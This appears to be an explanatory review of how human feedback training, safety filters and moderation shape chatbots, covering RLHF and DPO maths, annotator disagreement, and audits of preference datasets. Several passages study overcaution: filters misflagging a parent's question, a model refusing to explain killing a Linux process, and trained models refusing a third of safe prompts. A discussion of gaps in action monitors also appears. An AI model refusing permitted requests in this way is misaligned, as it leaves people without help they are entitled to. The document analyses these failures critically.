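# Human feedback, safety filters and content moderation in large language models: how far they make a system human-centred

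## What human-centred means, and where each measure acts

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Developers train it on an enormous collection of writing, most of it from the web. It can answer questions, draft letters and write code, but it can also repeat abuse, invent facts or explain how to do something dangerous. Providers, the companies that train these models or run services on them, therefore shape what the models produce, mainly in three ways. They train the model further on human feedback, meaning people's judgements of its answers. They run safety filters, separate programs that check what goes in and what comes out. They also moderate content, using software and human reviewers to enforce their usage rules on messages and accounts.

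Each of these measures puts human judgement into the system. Whether that makes the system human-centred depends on what the term means, and it has an older and stricter use than its current popularity suggests.

### From ergonomics to AI

The idea of being human-centred comes from the design of ordinary machines and software. The reference text is Part 210 of *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), a voluntary standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It defines human-centred design as an approach to development that "aims to make interactive systems more usable" by focusing on how people use a system and by applying knowledge of ergonomics and usability. It uses "human-centred" rather than "user-centred" because a system also affects people who never use it.

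The standard's requirements, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Ergonomics of Human-System Interaction* (2023) reproduces unchanged for India, require designers to plan human-centred work into every phase of a product's life, from conception to maintenance. Users should take part throughout, and they should reflect the range of people the system is for. A company that builds a product on its own and then asks customers whether they like it falls well short of this.

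Under the standard, user involvement should be "active", but the committee counts "acting as a source of relevant data" as active involvement, alongside taking part in design and evaluating solutions. A generous reading could include anyone whose conversations a chatbot provider stores. For mass-market products, the committee also accepts "appropriate representatives" in place of users. That is sensible for a vending machine, but it matters much more when the product is a general-purpose chatbot and the provider picks the representatives.

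*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Stanford University, gives an example of what early involvement can change. The researchers behind GPTCoach, a chatbot that encourages physical activity, began by interviewing health experts and prospective users. The experts said they stay "in the passenger seat", help clients find their own goals and hold back advice that nobody asked for. This changed both what the team built and how it judged success. The obvious design would have been to collect data on users, such as readings from a wearable device, and have a model give out exercise plans and advice. Trained experts later coded the transcripts and found the chatbot's conversational strategies consistent with the interviewed experts' approach, or neutral, over 93% of the time, though it still fell short of skilled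 practitioners in some respects. The lead researcher on GPTCoach is also an author of the survey, so the account is not independent. The approach is also harder to apply to a general chatbot, which has no obvious set of experts to interview.

The term "human-centred" has a looser meaning when applied to AI. In a critical review of research that uses the term, Capel and Brereton (2023) found "considerable ambiguity" about what it means to frame, design and evaluate human-centred AI. *A Systematic Literature Review of Human-Centered, Ethical, and Responsible AI* (Tahaei, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) summarises their map of the field, which covers explainable AI, human-centred approaches to design and evaluation, human-AI teamwork, and AI ethics. Under Capel and Brereton's new definition, which *Next Steps for Human-Centered Generative AI* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2023) quotes in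 full, human-centred AI uses data to "empower and enable its human users" while revealing its values, biases, limitations and the ethics of its data gathering, so that people can contest how it works.

*What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (Guest, 2025) collects several definitions with a different emphasis from ISO's. Researchers at IBM describe systems that amplify human abilities rather than displace them, preserve human control and respect privacy. A European Union briefing starts from fundamental rights and human dignity. Because IBM's list describes a finished product, a company could in principle satisfy it without consulting anyone. ISO's definition describes a way of working, which a company could follow faithfully and still ship something that leaves its users worse off. A useful definition for chatbots needs to cover both the product and the process. On that basis, a system is human-centred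 to the extent that its makers design it around the needs, judgement and participation of the people who use it or whom it affects.

### The people involved

Ziems and colleagues sort these people into four groups. Data workers label text, rank model outputs and look for harmful behaviour before release, and some of them spend long periods reading disturbing material. Their rankings become the "human preferences" that the model is trained to satisfy, although project managers and clients often choose the values that the workers apply. Model developers choose the data, the training objective and the tests. End users include pupils doing homework and people looking for company, and most of them have relatively little influence over design. Indirect stakeholders never use the system but can be affected by it, such as a patient whose doctor uses a model to write up clinical notes.

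The survey also counts data subjects, the people whose writing, images or personal details are in the training data, as data workers. It is better to count them separately, as Chen and colleagues do in their own list of stakeholders. Annotators, whom a provider or contractor recruits to write, compare or label model outputs, know that the work exists, but many data subjects do not know that they contributed anything. Grouping them together makes it easy to miss that a provider could treat its annotators well without ever asking the people whose words make up most of the data.

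### Five tests

Whether a measure serves these people comes down to five questions.

- Representation: whose judgement counts? If every annotator who compares answers about raising children lives in the same country, the model picks up that country's idea of good parenting.
- Benefit: does the user come out better off? A student who gets warm praise for a weak essay may enjoy the answer and then fail the course.
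- Inspectability: can outsiders examine the data, rules and decisions behind the model's behaviour? A journalist who wants to know why a chatbot avoids a political topic gets nowhere if the provider keeps its rules private.
- Consent: did people agree to their part in it? A widower who wrote on a bereavement forum in 2012 was not volunteering to train a chatbot.
- Control: can users see, change or refuse the settings that govern how the model treats them? A crime novelist may have no way to relax a filter on violence.

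These aims can conflict. A filter that blocks talk of overdoses may protect a teenager in crisis while taking control away from a nurse with a routine question. Publishing the training data would let outsiders inspect it but would also expose the people in it. Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Which Humans?*, a paper for the Computing Research Association, where they call for guidelines on anonymising datasets so that researchers can still spot gaps in representation. Asking for everyone's consent could also skew the data towards people who tend to agree.

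A system can pass a single test of human-centredness for some people and fail it for others. Chen and colleagues give the example of a small business that gets cheap artwork from an image generator, perhaps harming the artists whose work went into it. They also warn that too much control overwhelms users and too little leaves them unable to steer the output.

The ISO committee notes that the requirements of different users and stakeholders can contradict each other, and it recommends that designers resolve the conflicts and record the reasons and weights behind each trade-off. Outsiders can then ask for that record, though the recommendation doesn't settle whose requirements should take priority.

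### One message through a chatbot

Suppose a mother tells a chatbot that her twelve-year-old has swallowed some paracetamol and asks how much is dangerous. Much of what determines the reply happened months earlier, during the model's training.

In pretraining, the provider gathers a large body of text and adjusts the model until it predicts that text well. The text may include forum posts from worried parents, medical pages and nonsense. Developers also decide what to leave out, and Ziems and colleagues cite research on how developers' own values enter the quality filters they write to do this.

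Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, which does not by itself make it good at answering a worried parent's question. The provider then trains it on feedback. Annotators might compare two replies to a question about poisoning and prefer the one that opens with the emergency number. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the provider uses many such comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts what annotators prefer, and then trains the chatbot to score well on those predictions. Providers can also have another model do some of the judging by applying written rules, a method called AI feedback. The rules may draw on a behaviour specification, the provider's document on how its model should behave and whose instructions take priority.

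An input filter may check the message before the model processes it and give it a score for, say, self-harm. If the score passes the provider's threshold, the filter blocks the message, replaces the reply with a standard one or reroutes the conversation. Here it could wrongly flag the mother's message as a sign of self-harm risk and show her a crisis line when she needs a poison line. Blocking or declining a harmless request is called over-refusal.

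If the message gets through, the model writes its answer, often following extra instructions that the mother can't see. These come from a deployer, an organisation that builds a product on a provider's model and can set some of its options. For instance, a pharmacy chain might instruct its assistant to refer every question about doses to a pharmacist. The model itself may also decline to answer, because annotators tended to prefer cautious answers during its training. To the mother, that refusal can look exactly like one from the filter.

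An output filter may then check the answer and cut it off or replace it, even when the answer is correct. The next stage is account moderation, in which software looks for patterns across messages and accounts and can pass a case to a human reviewer, who may warn the user, restrict the account or close it. The mother will probably never hear from a reviewer, but a toxicologist who asks similar questions every day might.

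If the provider's terms allow it, the conversation can also go into the training data for a later model, a step users rarely think about. The mother is then a data subject as well as an end user.

### The dispute over the word

Ziems and colleagues think that developers turn to human concerns too late. They want developers to address these concerns from data sourcing through long-term maintenance, rather than patch them in later or leave them to a "cursory post-training stage". In their view, human-centred design gives users and other stakeholders a central role at every stage, while other approaches consider people's needs in only a small part of the process. By this standard, feedback training, filters and moderation are at a disadvantage because they all act after pretraining. Ziems and colleagues also acknowledge that the right course depends on whom you ask, that participation requires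 long work to build trust, and that it can become extractive if participants gain nothing from it.

Guest questions the label itself. She argues that all AI is already human-centric, because she defines AI as any relationship in which a device seems to take over some human mental labour, which includes using an abacus. On her account, devices differ in whether they enhance, replace or displace a person's own thinking, and in how thoroughly they hide the labour of others. She places chatbots at the bad end of both scales, since they conceal the programmers, the data and the low-paid workers behind them. Her conclusion that chatbots harm their users rests mostly on conceptual analysis and is too sweeping, because Ziems and colleagues report reduced loneliness and distress among some users as well as emotional dependence in others. Her point about hidden workers is much harder to dismiss, and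 the Stanford authors also make it.

In *Problematizing “Empowerment” in HCAI* (2023), Seberger, Choung and David are mainly concerned with power. They closely read three visions of human-centred AI from 2019 to 2022 and concluded that the "empowerment" offered was paternalistic, because designers grant it from above and assume that users have already given up the choice to refuse. The sample is small, but the criticism is serious. Drawing on the philosopher Hannah Arendt, *Making sense of the ‘Human’ in human-centered AI* (2025) adds that the prominent literature relies on an individualist and universal idea of the human and neglects political life, where people with different interests have to settle things together.

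These positions are closer than they sound. Mihalcea and colleagues support human-centred AI but ask which humans it centres, because a small group of developers often decides which problems are worth solving. They want design to start from the problem and involve the people it affects, and they accept that the answer "may or may not involve AI". I think the real disagreement is over whether taking part includes the power to reject a system altogether or only to improve it. Feedback, filters and moderation at most let people improve a system.

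Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, criticise a related phrase, "human in the loop", which they say reassures people without telling them what the human does. They cite a review of over a hundred studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, with losses on decision tasks and gains on creative ones. They advise asking whether the human is involved while the system learns or while it decides. Annotators are involved while it learns. They are in a loop, because their judgements go back into the model, but Wilson and colleagues point out that learning loops are not designed to provide oversight. The annotators have finished their work by the time the mother asks about the paracetamol, and if a moderator ever reads her message, it will probably be after she has had her answer.

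## Theory: how feedback becomes behaviour, and whose preferences it can hold

Annotators' judgements affect the answer given to the mother asking about paracetamol only through training, in which the provider uses thousands of comparisons between replies to change what the model is likely to write. Training captures only part of what annotators think.

### From comparisons to behaviour

RLHF started with simulated robots and games. As Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) recount in *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a critique of the method, researchers showed in 2017 that software could learn such tasks from human feedback on less than 1% of its interactions, without anyone writing a formula for success. This suits chatbots because most people can recognise a good reply to a worried parent, even though nobody can write an equation for one.

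Providers usually begin with demonstrations, which are good replies that people write to a set of prompts. They train the pretrained model to imitate these replies, so that it answers questions instead of continuing them. The trained model then writes two or more replies to each new prompt, and annotators pick the one they prefer.

To generalise from these choices, the provider builds a reward model. It takes a pretrained language model and swaps the last layer, so that the network processes a prompt and a reply and puts out a single number, the reward r. The Bradley-Terry formula, a standard statistical model of paired contests, converts rewards into predicted choices:

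P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal rewards give a prediction of 50%. If A's reward is one point higher than B's, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every reward doesn't change the predictions.

Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions match the annotators' choices as closely as possible. For each comparison, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is:

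loss = −log P(chosen reply preferred to rejected reply)

A reward model's loss is about 0.13 if it gave the chosen reply an 88% chance of being preferred and about 2.1 if it gave it a 12% chance, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

Reinforcement learning then uses the reward model as a stand-in for the annotators. The chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. The full objective is:

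average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the chatbot has moved from the model it started as. It is the average, over replies the new model writes, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each reply has become. The weight β sets how strongly this change is penalised. The penalty is needed because the reward model has learned only from the kinds of replies that annotators saw, and without it the chatbot can start producing strange text that scores well but that no annotator would choose. The provider picks β without any say from annotators, although it determines how much their judgements count against everything the model absorbed in pretraining.

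In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) found that most projects at the time trained their preference models on fewer than 50,000 feedback data points, far less data than pretraining uses.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. For a given reward and a given β, the best possible chatbot under the objective above has a known form:

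P(reply) ∝ P_start(reply) × exp(r(reply) / β)

Each reply keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, and a final rescaling makes the probabilities sum to one. DPO runs this backwards. Any change in probability from the starting model implies a reward:

r(reply) = β × log(P(reply) / P_start(reply)) + constant

The constant is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from another. The resulting loss contains only the two models' probabilities. The provider can train the chatbot on it directly, raising the probability of the chosen replies relative to the rejected ones. This removes the separate reward model and much of the engineering. As Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues point out, though, DPO still relies on the annotators' preference data. It also fits the same formula to the same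 choices, so it treats disagreements between annotators the same way a reward model does.

### When a model does the judging

Good human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so AI feedback replaces many of them. The provider gives a language model instructions, a prompt and two candidate replies, and uses the model's output as the vote. The rest of the training can stay the same. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that ranking outputs this way costs about a tenth as much as using human annotators.

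The method's best-known origin is Constitutional AI, which the AI company Anthropic described in 2022. A model drafts a reply to a provocative prompt, criticises the draft against a written principle and rewrites it, and Anthropic trains the model on the rewritten replies. A model then compares pairs of replies, judging which is less harmful and which a "wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would be more likely to give. Anthropic uses these judgements to train a reward model, then applies reinforcement learning as before. It kept human comparisons for helpfulness and replaced them only for harm.

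On questions of harm, this replaces the annotators' judgement with that of whoever writes the principles, usually a much smaller group inside the company. The advantage is that an outsider can read a one-sentence principle and object to it, which is much harder to do with a file of 50,000 comparisons. But a short principle also leaves a lot open. The rule-writers at Anthropic didn't define "polite", so the judging model applies whatever notion of politeness it picked up in pretraining. Some of the judgement therefore passes to the data subjects, whose writing supplied that notion.

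Providers have since moved from short lists of principles to long behaviour specifications, and both OpenAI and Anthropic publish theirs. In training, staff or a model can write example conversations that follow the specification, and a judging model can score responses against its text. Some developers have looked outside the company for the rules. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points to a collective version of Constitutional AI that draws its principles from public input.

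Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the feedback still comes from people. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues note that providers don't normally disclose who produced the preference data, and that they keep changing commercial models in ways outsiders can't follow. Some of the feedback attributed to people may also come from language models, because underpaid crowdworkers have an incentive to use them for the task. For arithmetic and code, developers can do without judges and reward answers that software has checked. So even when a company truthfully says it trained its model on human feedback, the public may learn very little about how many human judgements it used, or on which subjects.

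### What a single reward does with disagreement

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether an eleven-year-old should walk to school alone. Reply A is a plain yes with a reason. Reply B lists things to consider and gives no verdict. Reply C suggests asking the school. Of 100 annotators, 55 want a straight answer and rank A first, then B, then C. The other 45 think a chatbot should not give a verdict and rank B first, then C, then A. Every annotator compares every pair.

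A wins both of its comparisons by 55 to 45. But B has the most wins in total, 145 to A's 110 and C's 45, because all 100 annotators prefer B to C. When the provider fits a single reward to these choices, with A's reward set at 0, B scores highest at about 0.53 and C lowest at about −0.99.

| Comparison | Annotators who chose the first reply | Prediction of the fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55 of 100 | 37 of 100 |
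| A against C | 55 of 100 | 73 of 100 |
| B against C | 100 of 100 | 82 of 100 |

The fitted reward wrongly ranks B above A, and more data of the same kind would not help. One reward per reply can't reproduce a pattern in which A beats B, B beats C unanimously and A only just beats C. The best fit makes each reply's predicted wins add up to its actual wins (for A, 37 predicted against B and 73 against C make 110). A reply with a higher reward always has more predicted wins, so ranking replies by reward is the same as ranking them by total wins.

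Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when annotators differ in ways that the reward model has no data on, standard preference learning ranks replies by Borda count. Under this voting rule, a candidate gets a point from each voter for every rival whom that voter ranks lower, so engineers who pool comparisons from many people may be applying a voting rule without intending to.

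The proof assumes unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random, and the result depends on the second assumption. In the example, the fitted reward would rank A first if annotators compared A with B more than four and a half times as often as they compared each of the other pairs. A would also have won if annotators had never seen C, which was no one's favourite. Whoever decides which replies annotators see, and how often, can therefore change the outcome even if annotators' preferences stay the same.

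Reinforcement learning can then turn a narrow lead for one answer into a chatbot that almost always gives that answer. Suppose the starting model wrote A, B and C equally often. With β at 1, the trained chatbot would give B about 55% of the time, A 33% and C 12%. With β at 0.1, it would give B more than 99% of the time, and the 55 annotators who wanted a straight answer would almost never get one.

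Still, B may well be the better winner, because it is everyone's first or second choice, while A is the last choice of 45 people. The Borda count does worse when a minority has much more at stake than the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot that a company trains on its customers' ratings. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The majority gains a little convenience, but some poorer students never learn about a grant that could help them pay for college.

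Comparisons record which reply someone prefers, with nothing about how much. That undercuts the usual theoretical defence of pooling, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues trace to the economist John Harsanyi. If every person and the AI system obey the axioms of expected utility theory and share the same beliefs, and if the system must prefer whatever everybody prefers, then its utility has to be a weighted sum of theirs:

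U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Calculating average utility requires knowing how strongly each person prefers one reply to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that outputs a fixed ranking from comparisons that record only which reply someone preferred can always recover average utility, however many comparisons it has. They also proved that the learned ranking does match average utility if hidden influences scatter people's judgements in the same way for every reply. This second result covers tired or careless annotators, but not a split between rich and poor families, which affects some replies much more than others.

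Borda voting also rewards strategic lying. If 36 of the 55 annotators who like A pretended to prefer C to B, B's total would fall to 109 and A would win with 110. Paid annotators seldom have a reason to try this, and they rarely know what the other annotators think. An organised group of users whose ratings feed into training has more reason to try it.

### Preferences, standards and welfare

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a more basic objection, which would hold even if the pooling were perfect. They argue that what people say they prefer when asked can differ from what would be good for them, and from what they would favour after weighing everything, including other people's interests. In their example, developers ask users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Counting those answers is a fair way to measure immediate enjoyment but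 a poor way to decide whether the model should generate the stories, because the writers have a claim too.

Preferences also change. People adapt to what is available to them, and a habit-forming product can shape the preferences it then satisfies. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that scoring replies with one number is reasonable for narrow tasks, such as planning a trip or solving a maths problem, where people readily trade one consideration against another. They conclude that it is unsuitable for an assistant that accompanies someone through life.

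This counts less against RLHF as companies practise it than it first seems to, as the critics concede. An annotator who prefers the reply that opens with the emergency number is judging what a good answer to a frightened parent looks like, not reporting a personal taste. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that existing methods already train models towards standards like these, and that engineers misdescribe their work when they talk of matching human preferences.

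But the concession makes the question of representation harder, because if annotators are judging against a standard, most of them can be wrong about it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most annotators don't notice a form of anti-Semitic or sexist abuse, a model that learns from them will almost certainly cause harm. The procedure also doesn't check whether the user was better off a week later. Annotators judge a reply when they read it, so a flattering answer can beat a useful one.

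Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead to align each system with standards suited to its role, negotiated by everyone with a stake. Their ideal general assistant doesn't presume to know what someone values, leaves hard choices to the person who has to make them, and may refuse to help one person harm another. The developer should be able to justify the standards to each person affected, on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. This is attractive, and it fits the demand for participation better than RLHF does. But they don't say who would take part in the negotiation or what happens if it fails, and they describe their arguments as deliberately brief. A published behaviour specification is a written standard for an assistant's role, as they ask for, but in most cases one party has written it alone.

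### Helpful, honest and harmless

Much feedback training aims to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. Anthropic researchers proposed these three criteria in 2021, and said they chose them partly for being simple and memorable. When Anthropic collected comparisons the following year, it mostly let crowdworkers interpret the words "as they see fit". Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues object that this leads to inconsistent judgements and leaves nobody committed to a view of what acceptable behaviour is.

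Kirk and colleagues make nearly the opposite complaint about other projects, whose detailed guidelines told annotators exactly what counted as a good answer and so imposed the provider's view on matters where people legitimately differ. Both complaints are fair, and a provider can't fully avoid both problems, because the less its instructions specify, the more annotators rely on their own values. Publishing the instructions would at least let others see which choice the provider had made.

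Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues also argue that Constitutional AI settles for a tolerable amount of harm, because it asks which of two replies is less harmful. This criticism is weaker than it looks, because comparisons only establish an order, and a harmless reply will be preferred whenever one is among the candidates. Their stronger criticism is that annotators judge isolated examples, while many harms appear only once people use a system in a particular setting. An annotator might find a reply about paracetamol doses equally acceptable whether a pharmacist or a suicidal teenager will read it.

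On honesty, they argue that a model can't express suitable uncertainty because it can't look inward. That goes too far, because we can test a model's calibration as we would a weather forecaster's, by checking whether events given an 80% chance happen about eight times in ten, whatever goes on inside the model. They do cite evidence that better calibration comes largely from getting more answers right, and that training for honesty can simply add more "unsure" language.

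The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is the easiest part of the critique to test, because Siththaranjan and colleagues measured it. They used a public Anthropic dataset in which annotators compared pairs of replies, judging half the pairs for helpfulness and honesty and the other half for harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and one on the whole dataset, then counted how often each model scored a harmful reply above a safe one on prompts designed to draw out dangerous content. The model trained on helpfulness did so 52.4% of the time, the model trained on harmlessness 3.7%, and the combined model 25.1%. On ordinary requests, the harmlessness model agreed with annotators about which reply was more helpful only 49.5% of the time, no better than chance, while the combined model agreed 68.2% of the time.

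So the criteria do conflict, and combining them in a single reward hides the conflict behind a compromise. The effect on users can be absurd as well as dangerous. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues give the example of an overcautious model that won't explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which only means stopping a program. They add that refusing a harmless request for a story about a trans person can itself do harm by implying that the subject is shameful.

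### Words and actions

All of this concerns what a model writes, but companies increasingly connect language models to tools that let the models send emails, change databases or buy things. McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, argues that RLHF and Constitutional AI cannot govern such actions, because they only adjust the probability of different pieces of text. Training can make a bad instruction to a tool unlikely but not impossible, and small probabilities add up over long tasks.

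McCann's argument rests on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result which states that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem applies to the property "never breaks the company's policy". McCann concludes that checks on behaviour will always leave gaps. He calculates that if a monitor covers 99% of the ways a system can act, and each action has an independent 1% chance of falling outside that coverage, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 actions goes unchecked.

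He proposes separating the part of the system that computes from the part that acts. The program can only issue structured requests, such as "send this email to this address", and a single gate approves or refuses each one by checking permissions. The gate only has to read the request, not understand the program.

The theorem is sound, but it shows less about everyday systems than the paper's framing suggests. It covers arbitrary programs, and McCann accepts that the problem can become decidable for restricted ones. An unchecked action is not necessarily harmful, so the 63% does not estimate damage. McCann is the sole author and is affiliated with a company, Mashin. His timing tests, in which the gate added almost no delay, come from a single system.

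When a chatbot only returns text, a person decides whether to act on it, and the mother can still ring a poison line first. When the same model manages her calendar and her bank account, feedback about the tone and accuracy of its replies gives little guidance on what it should be allowed to do. A gate of McCann's kind could give her real control, for example by requiring her approval for every payment, but it would not settle which rules the gate should apply. McCann says that a system with a bad policy would enforce it faithfully, and he treats training and gates as complementary.

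### Keeping the disagreement in view

If RLHF already works like an election, developers could at least choose the voting rule deliberately. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) makes this case using social choice theory, the study of how groups reach decisions from conflicting preferences. In the example of the walk to school, a simple majority between each pair picks A, while the Borda count and a rule that protects whoever would be least satisfied both pick B. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest further options, such as a veto for copyright holders or extra weight for the people a harm would affect most, who also tend to know more about it.

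Outsiders could inspect an explicit rule and argue about it. Such a rule is hard to apply, though, because annotators rarely rank the same set of replies and a chatbot keeps producing new ones. Kirk and colleagues describe one way round this. Researchers at DeepMind trained a model to predict which statements on moral and political questions each participant would endorse, then combined the predictions with an explicit formula to find a statement the group could accept. A classic theorem shows that dishonest voting would still be possible, since any fixed rule for choosing among three or more options, each of which can win, is open to it unless one voter decides everything.

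Siththaranjan and colleagues instead change the reward model so that it predicts a range of possible scores for each reply, not a single number. The range is narrow for a reply that everyone finds mediocre and wide for one that some love and others hate. On the Anthropic data, the observed text explained 53% of the variation in scores when they mixed the two kinds of judgement, against 77% and 89% for each kind alone. The disagreement showed up in the measurements even though nobody had told the model that the annotators were following two sets of instructions. A provider could use this signal to find the questions that divide its annotators, and then ask them why.

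The range can also guide training. When the researchers scored each reply by the bottom end of its range, one version of their model preferred the harmful reply in 13.4% of cases, against 25.1% for the ordinary combined model. Its agreement with annotators on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The improvement came from using the bottom of the range, since the same model without it preferred the harmful reply in 32.1% of cases. They tested the reward models rather than a chatbot trained on them, so the effect on real conversations is uncertain. This scoring also marks down anything a minority strongly dislikes, so where people legitimately disagree it will favour bland answers, even for those who would have welcomed a plain one.

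Personalisation avoids the vote by giving the 55 annotators their straight answer and the 45 their list of considerations. Kirk and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF is already a haphazard form of personalisation, because it fits the model to a small and unrepresentative group of crowdworkers. They think it would be better to personalise openly and for the actual user. They propose three tiers, in which no lower tier can override a higher one. At the top, the company that supplies the model must block content that is likely to be illegal, such as terrorist material or threats of violence. In the middle, that company or the one that builds the application may add its own restrictions and requirements. At the bottom, users choose how they want the model to respond.

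Personalisation gives users more control than any voting rule, but they choose last, from whatever the two tiers above have left. If the companies in the middle tier add many restrictions, a user's choice may shrink to tone and length. Kirk and colleagues warn that too much personalisation is also dangerous. A model that adapts to someone's beliefs can reinforce prejudices, build a detailed profile of them and encourage dependence, and across a society it may deepen political divisions. Users would also be doing unpaid work by supplying the feedback. New users have not yet given any, so the model must at first rely on what it learned from other people.

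## The feedback data: who gave the judgements, and what they contain

Real feedback datasets often come from only a few dozen people, fewer than the 100 hypothetical annotators who split over the walk to school. Providers seldom disclose who judged their commercial models, so most of what outsiders know comes from datasets and papers that researchers have published.

### A few dozen people

InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, made RLHF the standard method. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to give the feedback, through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Applicants were tested on how well they spotted harmful outputs and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different demographic groups. The contractors worked from written instructions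 and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. They ranked four to nine replies to each prompt, and a ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Over 96% of the data was in English.

Two contractors picked the same reply 72.6% of the time, compared with 50% if they had chosen at random. The researchers called this quite high, and it is for questions this open, but the contractors still disagreed on more than one comparison in four. A second group, from the same two companies but without the screening test, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%. The researchers also split their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four of them at a time. These models predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy and those of the left-out group with 69.6%, so the reward model hadn't simply learned the quirks of a few individuals.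 The experiment can't show whether it would match the public, since every contractor came through the same two companies.

OpenAI also decided which standard the contractors applied. It had them put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, which the researchers said were what they really cared about.

Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which supplied the comparisons in Siththaranjan and colleagues' experiments, came from a somewhat larger group. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, reports that 115 annotators made the dataset's 169,352 comparisons, an average of nearly 1,500 each. All the comparisons are in English, only one person judged each prompt, and the published files don't identify who made which choice. Nobody outside Anthropic can therefore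 use the files to measure how often the annotators would have disagreed.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety dataset from Peking University. The team used "over 28 annotators" and a language model to label 265,000 question-and-answer pairs, which would be around 9,000 pairs per annotator if the annotators had divided them evenly and worked without the model. Language models also wrote more than three-quarters of the prompts. The team sorted harmful answers into 19 categories, including drugs, violence, animal abuse, endangering national security and disrupting public order. A team in another country might well have drawn up a different list.

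Ji and colleagues report that people labelling jointly with a model produced more consistent results than people labelling alone, as they did for a sibling dataset, *BeaverTails* (2023). The *BeaverTails* crowdworkers agreed 81.68% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 62.39% of the time on which of two answers was more helpful and 60.91% on which was less harmful. Deciding whether an answer breaks a rule is evidently easier than ranking two answers. The extra consistency from joint labelling could come from the model catching people's careless mistakes, or equally from people going along with the model.

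OpenAssistant, an open project from 2023, relied on volunteers instead. They knowingly gave their time to a project they believed in, so the dataset does well on consent. Anyone could join, but the dataset is still unrepresentative, because 89.1% of the contributors surveyed were male and their median age was 26.

### What "harmless" came to mean

Counting annotators reveals little about what they chose, so someone has to read the data. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) did this for the Helpful and Harmless dataset in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, which they believe was the first external audit of a preference dataset. They could do so because Anthropic had published the data, which other developers had by then used to train more than 200 models.

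Anthropic collected its feedback data in two parts. For the helpful part, about 73% of the total, crowdworkers asked a model for advice or assistance and chose the better of two replies. For the harmless part, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and then marked the more harmful of two replies, ignoring every other quality. Anthropic hoped that letting them interpret "harmful" for themselves would make the data more varied.

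The auditors used software to group the provocations by topic. Most concerned racism, violence, theft, drugs and other things that almost anyone would call harmful, but some did not. One crowdworker asked whether time flows only forward, and another asked what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup. Others asked about bestiality and violent crime. The dataset gives every comparison equal weight.

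Next came the reading. The auditors went through 400 conversations to work out categories, then applied these by hand to a random 4,200 of the 42,000 replies that crowdworkers had preferred as less harmful:

- 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model declined for a good reason or explained why the request was harmful.
- 44.5% were unhelpful. The model produced nonsense, repeated the question or failed to understand it.
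- 43.7% were harmful, and the auditors concluded that crowdworkers had chosen them only because the other reply was worse.

Asking only which reply is less harmful works when one of the replies is harmless, but few pairs in this dataset included a good refusal. Training on the other pairs can push a chatbot towards racist text if the rejected reply was more racist. When the preferred reply is gibberish, training teaches the chatbot that failing to understand is a safe response.

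To see what models learn from this, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small, older models, chosen because they had not already had extensive safety training. They trained one version of each on the helpful part alone and another on the whole dataset, then tested them on a mix of unsafe prompts and safe prompts that sound dangerous. The GPT-2 version trained on the helpful part refused almost nothing. The version trained on the whole dataset refused 61% of the unsafe prompts, but also 34% of the safe ones. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of its replies, against 0.1% for the helpful-only version, often because it was apologising for not understanding.

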